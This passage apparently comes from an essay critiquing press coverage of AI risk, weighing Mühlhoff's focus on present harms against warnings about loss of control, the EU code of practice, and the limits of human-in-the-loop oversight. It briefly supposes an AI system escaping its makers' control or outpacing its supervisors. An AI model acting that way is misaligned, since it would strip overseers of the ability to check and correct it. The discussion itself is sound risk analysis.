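Mühlhoff belongs to the first group. He rejects the idea that AI is an autonomous machine intelligence and prefers the term "human-assisted AI", because every system depends on people who leave data behind, label examples for low pay or correct the output by using it. He thinks AI will do less to replace workers than to place them in systems that monitor them and make them more interchangeable. He also takes into account the water and energy used to develop models.

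He traces the beliefs of the AI industry's leaders to transhumanism, the idea that technology should take people beyond their biological limits, and to longtermism, the view that shaping the distant future is among our most important moral tasks. He sees eugenic, elitist and anti-democratic tendencies in both. He considers entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel especially worrying because they combine promises of salvation through technology with political ambition. He sees "a certain fascistoid potential" in that combination.

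This is a reason to watch what such men do with their power. It does not show that warnings about loss of control are mistaken, because a person with objectionable motives can still be right about a danger. People can also take the warnings seriously without accepting longtermism. If a system could escape its makers' control within ten years, it would threaten people alive now, and concern for them would be reason enough to act. heise online's report quotes Mühlhoff and Pesch, who both spoke about present dangers, but nobody who fears loss of control, so its readers did not get this reply.

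The code of practice covers both kinds of danger. It requires signatories to always assess four systemic risks: loss of control, large-scale manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. heise online's article on the code mentions weapons, digital attack tools, discriminatory content and bad health advice, but not loss of control.

Mühlhoff doubts that a "human in the loop", a person who checks an AI's decisions before they take effect, offers much protection, because in practice people lack the time. He has present systems in mind, such as one that sorts applications faster than a clerk can read them. But the other side could use the same argument, since a supervisor with too little time to check today's software would have even less chance of stopping a faster and more capable system that was doing something its makers never intended.
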